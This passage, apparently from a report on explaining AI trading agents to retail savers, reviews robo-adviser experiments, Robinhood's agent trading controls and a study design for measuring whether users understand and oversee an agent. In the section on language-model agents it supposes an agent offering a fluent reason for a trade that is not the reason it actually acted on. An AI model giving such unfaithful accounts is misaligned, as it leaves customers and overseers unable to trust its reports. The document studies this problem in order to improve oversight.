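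Distrust explains only part of the gap between advice and automatic execution. In the last week, only 42% of the people who received advice used the investment platform, and many of the others probably did not bother. The £2.55 lost under automatic execution is better evidence of what distrust costs, because people who never overruled the algorithm would have lost nothing by this measure.

Some people overruled the algorithm because they misjudged an asset. That asset turned £100 into £120 in two of three equally likely situations and into £36 in the third. A mixture of the other assets turned £100 into £123, £123 and £42, so it was better in all three. One participant planned to overrule "the bot" and emailed the researchers to say that the inferior asset was clearly the most attractive. The algorithm gave no reasons for its advice. Those three pairs of numbers would have been an excellent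 explanation, because anyone could check them without trusting the algorithm.

Others seem to have reacted to bad luck. Under automatic execution, people departed further from the advice after a week in which every risky asset lost money. Each week's result was an independent random draw, so such a loss was no evidence against the algorithm. Lambrecht and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the pattern was much weaker and not statistically significant among people who only received advice.

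The advice was always right for the attitude to risk it assumed, so this experiment tested only the top row of the table at the start of this section. People were reluctant to intervene, which protected them from their own mistakes. If the agent had been unsound, they would have been left with its mistakes by not intervening, and automatic execution could easily have been the worst of the three arrangements.

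The design of an adviser can also stop people from using good advice. *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?* (Back, Morana and Spann, 2023) reports two experiments, with real payments, on the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Access to a robo-adviser reduced this tendency, mainly by making people less reluctant to sell at a loss. A named adviser that people could question in ordinary language helped less than one with a plain button, although both gave the same advice. People asked the human-like adviser for advice less often, and the difference in how much the two helped disappeared when the advice arrived automatically.

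A reminder may therefore recover some of the benefit without giving the agent control. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* describes employees in savings plans whose robo-adviser alerted them when their investments moved too far from the planned mix. They could ignore the alerts, but those who followed them stayed closer to their plan.

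## Field trials and trading services in use

*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) tested an explanation on clients of a French robo-adviser to see whether it matters when people invest their own money.

### A chart for French savers

The clients, who were opening a life-insurance savings plan, first filled in a questionnaire about their income, wealth, attitude to risk and how soon they might need the money. A fixed scoring rule then gave each client a risk profile from 2 to 10. Profile 2 puts 15% of the money in shares and 70% in a euro fund, which protects the capital, while profile 10 puts everything in shares. Clients could accept the recommended profile, or open a panel comparing all the profiles and choose another.

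The platform randomly assigned each client to see either a chart about the recommended profile or no explanation. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts, 2,291 with the chart and 2,354 without. The platform classed 87% of these clients as novices in financial experience and 61% as beginners or below in financial knowledge. The trial did not record what they knew about machine learning.

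Clients accepted the recommended profile in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% without it. If the contracts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to +3.5 percentage points, so a large effect in either direction is very unlikely. The table, calculated from Boulu-Reshef and colleagues' counts, shows that the chart mattered little compared with the recommendation itself.

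| Recommended profile | Money in shares | Contracts | Accepted without chart | Accepted with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 15–50% | 1,069 | 85% | 84% |
| 7 | 60% | 391 | 65% | 65% |
| 8 | 70% | 1,120 | 48% | 49% |
| 9 | 80% | 1,869 | 36% | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 196 | 80% | 84% |

Clients who rejected the recommendation chose a riskier profile in 1,645 contracts and a safer one in 448. Among those who rejected profile 8, nearly three-quarters chose profile 10, with or without the chart. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that many clients had already decided to put everything in shares, in which case explaining the scoring rule was unlikely to change their minds.

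The chart did not change how people used the website either. Clients with and without it went through the sign-up process and opened the comparison panel about equally often, and they made similar numbers of changes.

The device made more difference. Clients on a phone had about 37% higher odds of accepting than clients on a computer. A 50% chance of accepting on a computer would correspond to about 58% on a phone. Phone users also opened the comparison panel less. Nobody assigned the devices at random, however, so people who invest by phone may differ from those who use a computer. They may also accept more because comparing nine portfolios on a small screen is tedious.

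First-time users had about 39% higher odds of accepting than returning users, but this comparison wasn't randomized either. The paper's tables show that first-time users opened the panel and changed profiles more often, although its introduction describes returning users as exploring more.

### What the chart could have taught

The chart had bars for investment horizon, likelihood of withdrawing money, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Each bar was an average over all clients with the same profile, so clients saw the same bars in all 926 contracts where the platform recommended profile 9 and showed the chart. One client might have reached profile 9 through a long horizon and another through great wealth, but neither could tell from the chart which of their own answers had mattered.

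The bars are also confusing because their length can be read in two ways, and the paper describes them in both. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues say that length shows the importance of each factor in the score, but the two ends of the horizon scale were labelled "short-term" and "long-term". A client would naturally take a long bar to mean that people with this profile invest for a long time. If length shows importance, a long bar means that the horizon counted heavily, which could be just as true of someone who needs the money next year.

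The platform's designers could have made a better chart, showing each client how their own answers affected the score. They can see the complete scoring rule, so they would not have needed SHAP or a surrogate model to do this. A trading agent's developers have no such rule. The trial therefore tested one rather vague explanation of a simple program, and a more personal explanation might have worked better.

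The chart could have improved understanding without changing the acceptance rate, for example by helping 50 clients see that the recommendation suited them and 50 others see that it didn't. Some of the people who turned down profile 9 for profile 10 may have understood the choice, while others may have looked only at last year's returns. The trial included no comprehension questions to distinguish these groups, and it didn't measure which recommendations were right for the client.

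Boulu-Reshef and colleagues counted only signed contracts, because the platform kept the number of people who started signing up confidential. The results therefore exclude anyone who gave up because the chart confused them. The group with the chart signed 63 fewer contracts, a difference that chance could easily produce if the platform assigned people evenly.

They also did not preregister the trial (publish their analysis plan in advance), citing confidentiality and the platform's timetable. This matters little for the main result of no effect, since choosing analyses afterwards is more likely to produce a false effect than to hide a real one. It matters more for the one effect that appeared. Among clients on computers who chose a safer profile than the recommended one, those with the chart moved further down the scale. This effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether people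 had used the platform before. The comparison was also not truly random, because the chart could have influenced who chose a safer profile.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suggest that platforms wanting to preserve acceptance could test lighter explanations on computers, or give the details after the client has confirmed. This makes sense for a company that measures success by acceptance, but savers should be wary of it. An explanation given after the decision cannot help the client make it, and such a company could end up hiding the information that leads clients to refuse unsuitable advice.

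### A banker's name on the advice

In the German savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues, clients did respond differently when a banker used an AI system to produce the advice than when the advice came from the system alone. The advice was about investing in personal loans, which the bank was considering offering to its customers. The system used a neural network trained on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and its predictions were right for 73% of loans not used in training. Twenty-seven bankers saw its risk ratings and then made their own recommendations.

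In autumn 2021, research assistants approached customers in two branches, and 130 of them gave usable answers. For each of ten loans, a customer had €100 of the study's money to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and again after seeing a recommendation and a risk rating. Twenty people drawn at random received the real outcome of one of their decisions.

Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from a banker working with one. On the four loans for which the two sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 68% of the time with the AI system alone and 79% with the banker involved. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for the differences in advice. It was 21 points on the riskier loans and about nine points on the others, though the smaller gap could be due to chance.

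A third group received the joint advice without any mention of AI and followed it about as closely. Customers therefore seem to have followed the advice because a banker was involved, rather than because they reasoned that a banker and a computer would catch each other's mistakes.

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in an online experiment with 87 people. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants who believed a banker was involved followed it in 71% of decisions, compared with 65% for those who believed it came from the AI system alone. Before learning who their adviser was, participants had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time, so expected accuracy is unlikely to explain why they followed the banker more often. Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, a feeling of comfort with the adviser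 that was stronger among people who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence is thin. They estimated that emotional trust raised agreement with the advice by four percentage points among unsure people (95% interval 0.5 to 7.6), and they measured emotional trust with only two questionnaire items.

In the bank, both sources gave the right recommendation on seven of the ten loans, so customers gained by following either. Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 45% higher when a banker was involved. That figure comes from the logarithm of the payoff plus one, so it does not mean 45% more money. On that scale, going from €0 to €100 counts about fifty times as much as going from €100 to €110, so the figure probably reflects how often people avoided losing nearly everything on a loan.

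If the advice had been bad, the same reassurance would have cost customers money, as Yang and colleagues warn. Their main results show how closely people followed the advice on riskier and safer loans, but not whether people were better at rejecting the three wrong recommendations. They also did not ask customers how the network rated loans. A trading service that added "checked by our investment team" to every recommendation could therefore get customers to confirm more of them without improving the trades or anyone's understanding of them.

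The French clients were investing their own savings and many had a plan, while the German customers were investing the study's money in something new to them. The German customers were probably easier to influence by any means, so the difference in results isn't good evidence that a banker persuades people better than a chart.

### Trading agents for retail customers

Neither experiment involved an agent that trades by itself. Ordinary customers have been able to use such agents since 2026. The American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account in May, and built agents into its app in September. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access. More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for the earlier, more technical version.

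In the app, a customer names the agent, chooses a language model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". A feature called Loops is meant to let the agent check the market every morning or run a strategy overnight. Roberts describes Loops as part of the new service, but Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists it as coming soon.

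An agent that a customer connects to Robinhood trades from a separate account that the customer has to fund. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can still read everything in the customer's other accounts, including balances, past orders and account numbers. Once the customer shares these data with an AI company, that company's terms, not Robinhood's, apply to the data.

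Accounts differ on how much the customer has to approve. Roberts describes confirmation as opt-in, but according to Robinhood's product page, approvals are on by default. For agents that customers connect themselves, the comparison site Finder reports that the approval feature is not yet available to everyone. Customers can also tell these agents to act without asking. The table lists the main controls and their limits.

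| Stage | What the customer gets | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before a trade | A request to approve the order, on by default for agents in the app | The customer can allow trades without approval |
| After a trade | A notification, an activity feed, and a running profit or loss | They report what the agent did, and not why |
| Amount at risk | A separate account and limits on the size of trades | The agent can still lose everything in that account |
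| Stopping | A button that disconnects the agent | Robinhood warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time |

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes a tool that lets the agent simulate an order and receive warnings before placing it, but the customer depends on the agent to run the tool and pass on the warnings.

Approval works best for customers who trade rarely. Someone who asks for $200 of Ford shares can easily check that the order matches the request. An agent that looks for opportunities overnight has to wait until morning for approval or trade without it. Roberts reports that in late September agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If they all belonged to those 150,000 or so accounts, that would be an average of about 200 times a day per account. The figure probably includes requests for prices and other data, but an owner who had to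 approve even a tenth as many orders, about 20 a day, would soon be approving them without reading them.

The activity feed has a different weakness. It shows a running profit or loss, which may lead customers to judge each trade by a result that could be luck. Customers also have to consider the cost of running the agent. Robinhood planned to offer one of OpenAI's cheaper models free until the end of 2026 and to charge for the others by use. Its executives expect the cost to be negligible for most transactions, but a strategy that needs a lot of research could cost more.

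Robinhood was the only broker offering agents to non-technical customers on this scale when Roberts wrote. Public, eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let users connect their own agents.

### When the agent writes its own reasons

Most of these agents are built on language models. Robinhood's own agents use general-purpose language models, and the outside platforms it lists include Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. A customer with enough technical skill could perhaps connect a program that uses a trading policy learned through reinforcement learning, but the typical customer will talk to a chatbot that can place orders.

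Language-model agents change what has to be explained. The trading agents described earlier each have one policy, which training has fitted to a stated reward. A language-model agent's trade depends on the model, the customer's instruction, the earlier conversation, and whatever news and data the agent finds that day. The customer can also switch to another model, and might then have to learn to predict the agent all over again.

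The customer's instruction can make the agent much easier to understand. One of Robinhood's examples is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. If the agent follows this instruction, the customer wrote the rule and can check it using only the activity feed. If the share falls from $50 to $48.90 in a day, a drop of 2.2%, the agent should buy, but if it falls only to $49.20, a drop of 1.6%, it should not.

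Even so, the customer may not have considered that the rule, like the three-day agent, keeps buying during a long decline. After ten such falls with no rises in between, the customer would have put $1,000 into a share that had lost at least 18% of its value.

In another of Robinhood's examples, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. This leaves almost every decision to the agent. The customer can ask why it chose a company and will get a fluent answer, but the problem of whether that answer reflects how the agent made the choice differs from the fidelity problem developers face with a learned trading policy.

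A separate program explains a learned policy's trades, and developers can test its explanations against the policy. With a language-model agent, the same model that chose the trade also writes the explanation. If a customer asks why the agent bought shares in a chip supplier, it might cite strong orders in a quarterly report. That may be the reason, but the agent may instead have picked the company because its name came up often in the articles it read, and found the orders only after the customer asked. The report and the orders could be real either way, so checking the facts in the answer would not show which explanation is true.

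To find out whether the quarterly report led the agent to buy the company's shares, someone would have to remove the report, give the agent the same instruction and see whether it still bought them. They would have to repeat this several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. The firm that runs the model could do this for a past trade if it kept a record of what the agent had read, but a customer could not easily do so.

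Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support team can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what it did. This comparison would show a misunderstood order, such as a trade of 200 shares when the customer asked for $200 worth. It would show much less about whether the agent understood a request for a portfolio of little-known companies, since hundreds of different portfolios would fit that request.

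### Who is responsible for the trade

Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trading. The account is legally self-directed, and according to the support pages, an order placed by an agent is the customer's investment decision. Customers are also responsible for monitoring their positions and "ensuring the agent is operating as intended". LexBlog's *Agents at the gate* (2026), a legal commentary, notes how explicit Robinhood is about this division of responsibility.

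Robinhood also states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside AI agents that trade for its customers. Customers therefore have to notice faults themselves, in a product that Robinhood warns can move quickly and be difficult to monitor. To detect a fault, a customer would have to know what the agent was supposed to do and recognise when it was doing something else. Opening the account does not require customers to show that they can do this. The listed requirements are an existing account in good standing and a completed sign-up process.

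It is unclear who would be liable if an agent caused serious losses. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it likens acting on an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison works better for suggestions than for trades, because a friend cannot usually place an order from the customer's account.

Whether a service counts as advice can also affect whether customers are owed an explanation. The French robo-adviser recommends a particular portfolio to a particular client, and European rules on life insurance require such a service to explain how a plan fits the client. A company that hosts an agent may not have this duty if it is not an adviser, even when the agent has more influence over the customer's money than any questionnaire does.

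Two other European rules, both cited by Yang and colleagues, deal with human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, regulates decisions that rely solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, so it would apply to a trading agent only if the agent fell into that class. Oversight also doesn't ensure that customers understand a system, because a banker could check every recommendation it makes while the client understood none of them.

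In the savings-bank experiment, clients followed advice more closely when a banker had been involved, although the advice was no more accurate. If a rule requires human oversight but the overseer rarely catches mistakes, customers could trust bad advice more than if it had come from the machine alone. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues also caution regulators against assuming that a duty to be transparent will by itself increase trust or use. A regulator mainly concerned with protecting savers would want to know whether people who saw the explanation or the banker's name became better at refusing advice that was wrong for them, but neither study measured this.

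## How to test whether users understand a trading agent

To find out whether an explanation helps savers refuse bad advice, researchers have to know which advice is bad and record whether savers follow it. To test any other kind of understanding, researchers also need to give people a task, such as predicting a trade, and know the right answer.

### What each measure captures and misses

Rating scales are the easiest measure to use. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents a much-cited scale for "explanation satisfaction", defined as how well users feel they understand a system. In a test with eight volunteers, explanations written by experts scored an average of 42.75 points, while deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and partly wrong, scored 30.00. The scale can therefore probably detect obviously poor explanations.

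An explanation that sounds good but contains no useful information is much harder to detect from ratings. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans choose the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation. All three groups then did ten new cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

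People were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. The difference in error between useful explanations and no explanation was just short of statistically significant, but the group with useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses.

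Ratings can also fail to reflect better understanding. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how a team of agents coordinated. A new kind of summary improved their answers, but their ratings showed little preference for it.

Some researchers still rely on ratings as their main evidence of understanding. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 12 people answered "Does this explanation make sense?" for two examples, and three-quarters said yes to each. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports an average rating of 4.63 for a statement that the explanations helped people understand what the agents were doing. *ReShap* includes a prediction task, but in its "trust calibration task" people only rate how much they trust an agent. A trust rating alone can't measure calibration, which is how well trust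 matches performance.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists tasks that researchers could use instead. The table applies that list to trading and adds ratings and fault detection.

| Measure | Example for a trading agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How well do you understand the agent? | Whether the person is right |
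| Forward prediction | Will it buy, hold or sell tomorrow? | What the agent is trying to achieve |
| Goal identification | Which reward did its developers set? | What it will do next |
| Sub-goal prediction | What is it working towards over the next two weeks? | Often has no agreed right answer |
| Counterfactual question | Which change would have stopped this purchase? | Whether the purchase was sensible |
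| Fault detection | Is something wrong with this agent? | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Task score | How much money did the person make with the agent? | Whether understanding had anything to do with it |
| Time taken | How long did each answer take? | Whether a fast answer was clear or careless |

Forward prediction, in which users predict the agent's next action, is easy to mark, but Gyevnar and Towers point out that it can't be used with explanations that include that action. Most trading dashboards show the action at the top, so researchers have to hide it or let people study the dashboard first and then predict without the dashboard. Goal identification has a similar problem with explanations that name the goal, and it requires several agents with different rewards.

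Counterfactual questions suit trading agents well. The toy agent described earlier buys when the price is up 4% over ten days and daily moves are around 3%. A question might ask which of three changes would stop it from buying: a price rise of 3.6%, daily moves of 2.6%, or a price rise of 3%. The agent would still buy with either of the first two, which each give a score of 0.74, but not with the third, which gives 0.65. Finding the smallest change that alters a decision can take a lot of computing, as Gyevnar and Towers note, but checking three options only requires running the agent three times.

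Response time alone is a poor measure of understanding. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers took about equally long with three of the four explanation formats. With the fourth, a sentence about the agent's next action, correct answers took longer. People who spent more time overall were somewhat more accurate, but time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. If savers became faster with a new dashboard, the screen could be clearer, or they could have stopped reading it.

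Hoffman and colleagues recommend combining several tasks, because results from one may not match results from another. They cite an older experiment in which people controlled a simulated factory well but understood it poorly.

### Why ratings still belong in the test

Ratings can reveal that users dislike a dashboard, find its labels confusing, or feel that its explanations are too much work. A saver who hates the dashboard will probably stop opening it, even if they can predict the agent perfectly. Gyevnar and Towers want to keep ratings because they reveal such problems and because researchers can compare the ratings with people's answers. They warn that someone with a strong but wrong belief about an agent can be worse off than someone who had no explanation.

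A confidence rating after each answer makes this comparison possible. If people say on average that they are 80% sure and get 62% right, they are overconfident by 18 percentage points. If a dashboard raised accuracy from 60% to 62% and confidence from 65% to 80%, overconfidence would rise from 5 points to 18, which neither measure would show alone.

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend asking about trust repeatedly, since most trust questionnaires treat it as fixed and are given at the end of a study. For a trading agent, a sensible time to ask again is just after a loss.

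### One complete design

Suppose a broker wants to know whether its dashboard helps ordinary savers understand a trading agent. The agent moves money between cash and a share fund, and can buy, hold or sell once a day.

The researchers recruit people who have never taken a machine-learning course or worked in the field. They give everyone a short marked quiz on topics such as compound interest, inflation and spreading risk, and split them into higher- and lower-scoring halves. A quiz is better than asking people how much they know. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on using AI advice and noted that researchers mostly measure expertise by self-report.

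Within each half, a computer randomly assigns people to four groups. Everyone sees the prices and the agent's trades for 30 days. What else they see depends on their group.

| Group | What the screen adds |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Track record | The agent's profit, costs and largest loss |
| Empty explanation | The track record, plus charts and text that reveal nothing about the agent's reasons |
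| Real dashboard | The track record, plus the real explanations |

An empty explanation might read, "The agent weighed recent prices and its current holdings and concluded that buying offered the best prospects," which is true of every purchase. The explanation should be as long as the real text and as polished as the real charts, but it should not contain false reasons. Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations unsuitable as a baseline, and false reasons would make the real dashboard look better just by misleading the group that saw them.

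This group tests the danger Milani and colleagues raised of reasons that are plausible but unfounded. If people with the empty explanation trust the agent more than people with only the track record, the explanation's appearance alone has raised their trust. If people with the real dashboard do no better on the tasks than people with the empty explanation, they have learned nothing from the dashboard's reasons that the tasks can detect.

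Everyone does the same four tasks:

- **Predict trades.** People see the market on 20 days that are new to them, without any explanation, and say whether the agent will buy, hold or sell.
- **Identify the goal.** They see 20 short trading histories and say whether each agent's developers trained it for profit alone or also penalised losses.
- **Find the fault.** They see 20 more histories, ten of them from faulty agents, and say which agents have something wrong with them.
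- **Decide when to follow.** They make 40 investment decisions with the agent's advice and a cash bonus at stake.

In the goal and fault tasks, people judge agents they have not seen before, so each group keeps its own kind of screen. The researchers have to remove anything on these screens that names the reward.

Agents trained on different rewards can still trade alike. The researchers should therefore train several agents for each reward, run them all in the same simulated markets, and use only those that behave noticeably differently. Towers and colleagues also mention that their Ms. Pac-Man agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which could make the goals harder to recognise.

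Ignoring trading costs is a good fault to plant. Researchers train an agent without fees and then charge it 0.1% on every trade. The agent will make a $1,000 purchase with an expected gain of 60 cents, even though the fee is $1. Researchers should plant several kinds of fault and tell participants only that some agents are faulty. If every faulty agent ignored costs, participants could identify them by counting trades.

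### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the agent holds on 70% of days. Someone who knows nothing else about it can answer "hold" every time and be right 70% of the time, so a group that averages 76% has learned less than it seems. A fairer score measures how far people get from that baseline towards perfection:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.76 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.20$$

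Always saying "hold" scores zero, and 64% accuracy scores −0.20. By the same formula, someone who read Portelli's decision trees perfectly would score between 0.21 and 0.36, depending on the agent. A group that scored 0.20 with one of those trees might have understood nearly everything the tree shows about the agent, in which case the developers would need a better tree rather than clearer text.

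A study should report accuracy separately for the days when the agent traded. Those are the days when the agent moves the saver's money, and someone who always answers "hold" gets all of them wrong.

Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a near miss the same score as a large error. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) propose a score called loss in value, which is the agent's estimated value for the action it chose minus its estimated value for the action the person predicted. In one position of their board game, the agent valued its best move at 0.2118 and the second-best at 0.2009, so predicting the second-best move gave a loss of only 0.0109. In another position, predicting the second-best move gave a loss of 0.0427, about four times as much.

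The scoring method can change what researchers find. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of an explanation on 69 people with no background in AI, who made 17 predictions about an agent playing an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the versions on one prediction, while scoring by loss in value showed differences on six. One version listed the agent's top five moves from its previous turn. The list helped on three of the six predictions, but on the other three the game had just changed course and people relied on the outdated list.

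Loss in value has two weaknesses as a score for trading. Some agents output an action without estimating the value of the alternatives. Other agents' estimates can be wrong, and a person who expected a faulty agent to act sensibly would lose points. Loss in value is therefore a useful addition to the skill score, but not a replacement.

### Scoring fault detection

A person who catches seven of ten faulty agents may still be unable to tell faulty agents from sound ones, since somebody who called every agent faulty would catch all ten. The test therefore also needs to count how many sound agents the person calls faulty. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses both counts to measure the ability to tell two things apart separately from the readiness to say "faulty". *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have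 to catch inaccurate or unfair decisions by AI systems.

The ability is called d-prime:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate, the share of faulty agents the person catches, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound agents they wrongly flag. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share to a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. With a 70% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, d-prime is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78. D-prime is zero for someone who flags faulty and sound agents equally often.

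Someone who flags 70% of faulty agents and 40% of sound ones has a d-prime, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, of 0.78. Someone who flags 50% of faulty agents and 20% of sound ones has a similar d-prime of 0.84. With equal numbers of faulty and sound agents, both people are right 65% of the time, but the first leaves three in ten faulty agents running and the second leaves five in ten. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI system can shift how much evidence people demand before flagging a fault, and that accuracy scores don't reveal this shift. A reassuring dashboard could make savers slower to raise the alarm without changing their overall accuracy.

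With only ten faulty agents, some people will catch all of them, which makes their d-prime infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty agents, and adjusts false alarms the same way. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The correction also changes finite scores (seven hits and four false alarms give a d-prime of 0.70 instead of 0.78), so the researchers should apply it to everyone to keep scores comparable.

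How quickly a saver ought to raise the alarm depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reduces to

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

where $\beta^*$ is how many times likelier the evidence should be under "faulty" than under "sound" before the person acts. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty and stopping a sound one costs $20 in missed gains. If leaving a faulty one running costs $180, $\beta^*$ is 9 × 20/180 = 1, and the saver should act as soon as the evidence leans towards a fault. If it costs only $20, the saver should wait for evidence nine times likelier under a fault. The researchers can set the bonuses to match realistic costs and see whether people adjust.

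### Scoring reliance

The reliance task needs a simulated market because luck affects real profits. Researchers can restart the simulation thousands of times from the same day, with and without the purchase, and compare the average results. They then pay participants according to the average gain from each choice, so that the bonus rewards judgement rather than luck.

For each decision, a person first chooses whether to buy or stay out, then sees the agent's advice, and then makes a final choice. The first choice lets researchers tell whether the person followed the advice or already agreed with it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a similar sequence.

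*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several reliance scores. Two of them keep sound and unsound advice apart:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first choices corrected after sound advice}}{\text{all wrong first choices followed by sound advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first choices kept despite unsound advice}}{\text{all right first choices followed by unsound advice}}$$

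The table shows how two savers, Ana and Ben, might respond to the 40 pieces of advice. It assumes that both make the same first choices and never change their minds when the agent agrees with them.

| First choice | Advice | Cases | Ana switches | Ben switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sound | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Right | Unsound | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Right | Sound | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 6 | 0 | 0 |

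Ana and Ben both switch 11 times and end up agreeing with the agent in 31 of the 40 cases, so a broker's log would show no difference between them. But Ana scores 80% for relative AI reliance and 70% for relative self-reliance, while Ben scores 50% and 40%. Each starts with 24 right choices. Ana finishes with 29 and Ben with 23, so the advice helps Ana and slightly hurts Ben.

These scores use only the cases in which the person and the agent disagreed. A dashboard that teaches people about the market could change their first choices, and the groups would then be scored on different cases. The researchers should therefore also report the share of all final choices that were correct.

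The apartment-price experiments suggested that making a choice before seeing advice may itself protect people from bad advice, and a broker's confirm button doesn't require that first choice. Some participants should therefore see the advice immediately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often these participants accept advice, by comparing them with people who got none. If 40% choose correctly without advice and 70% do with sound advice, the advice raised the share by 30 points out of a possible 60, which gives an acceptance rate of 50%. This method works only for groups, not for individual savers.

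### A change in the market and a second test

After the four tasks, prices in the simulated market become twice as volatile and begin a long decline, while the agent keeps the same policy. People then make ten more predictions and ten more reliance decisions. The market change should make more of the agent's advice unsound, so that a person who understands the agent's limits has a reason to follow its advice less.

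A person who has only memorised common patterns, such as "it usually buys after a small dip", will probably do badly in unusual situations. Hamid and colleagues' list of five moves would have looked successful if they had tested it only while the game went as expected.

Four weeks later, the researchers invite everyone back for 20 new predictions and 20 new reliance decisions. Raees and Papangelis report little research on how reliance develops over time. A saver may read the explanations carefully in the first week and then confirm trades for years, so what people remember after a month matters more than immediate recall.

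### How many people it takes

Suppose each person answered only one goal question, and 60% of the group with the empty explanation got it right. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% with the real dashboard, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35} + 0.84\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.30}}{0.70 - 0.60}\right)^2 \approx 356$$

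where 0.65 is the average of the two rates.

Asking each person more questions reduces this number, but twenty answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from twenty people, because some people are better at the task than others. With $m$ questions per person, the researchers need

$$n_m = 356 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike one person's answers are. When $\rho = 0$, each answer is as informative as one from a new person, and when $\rho = 1$, asking the same person more questions adds no information.

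| Questions per person | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 356 | 356 |
| 4 | 116 | 143 | 196 |
| 10 | 68 | 100 | 164 |
| 20 | 52 | 86 | 154 |

The first few extra questions help most. If $\rho$ is 0.2, even a test with unlimited questions would need 71 people per group. Researchers can estimate $\rho$ with a small pilot. Towers and colleagues asked four questions about each explanation format and later wrote that they would consider ten or twelve, with fewer formats per person. The questions should also vary from person to person, because if everyone sees the same 20 trading histories, the result might depend on those histories being unusual.

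This design compares the real dashboard with three other groups, so a false result could arise by chance in any of three comparisons. Dividing the 5% risk by three raises the requirement from 356 to about 475 people per group if each person answers one question. With 20 questions each and $\rho$ at 0.2, the requirement is 114 per group. If 30% of those people don't return for the second test, the researchers have to start with 163 per group, or 652 in all. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants.

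Smaller effects require many more participants. The FCA calculated that its credit card experiment needed 2,215 people per group to detect a five-point difference, with the same correction for three comparisons. Splitting participants into halves by literacy quiz score and testing whether a dashboard helps one half ten points more than the other would take about four times as many people as detecting a ten-point benefit overall. With 652 people, the researchers can report results for each half, but they shouldn't conclude much from a modest gap between them.

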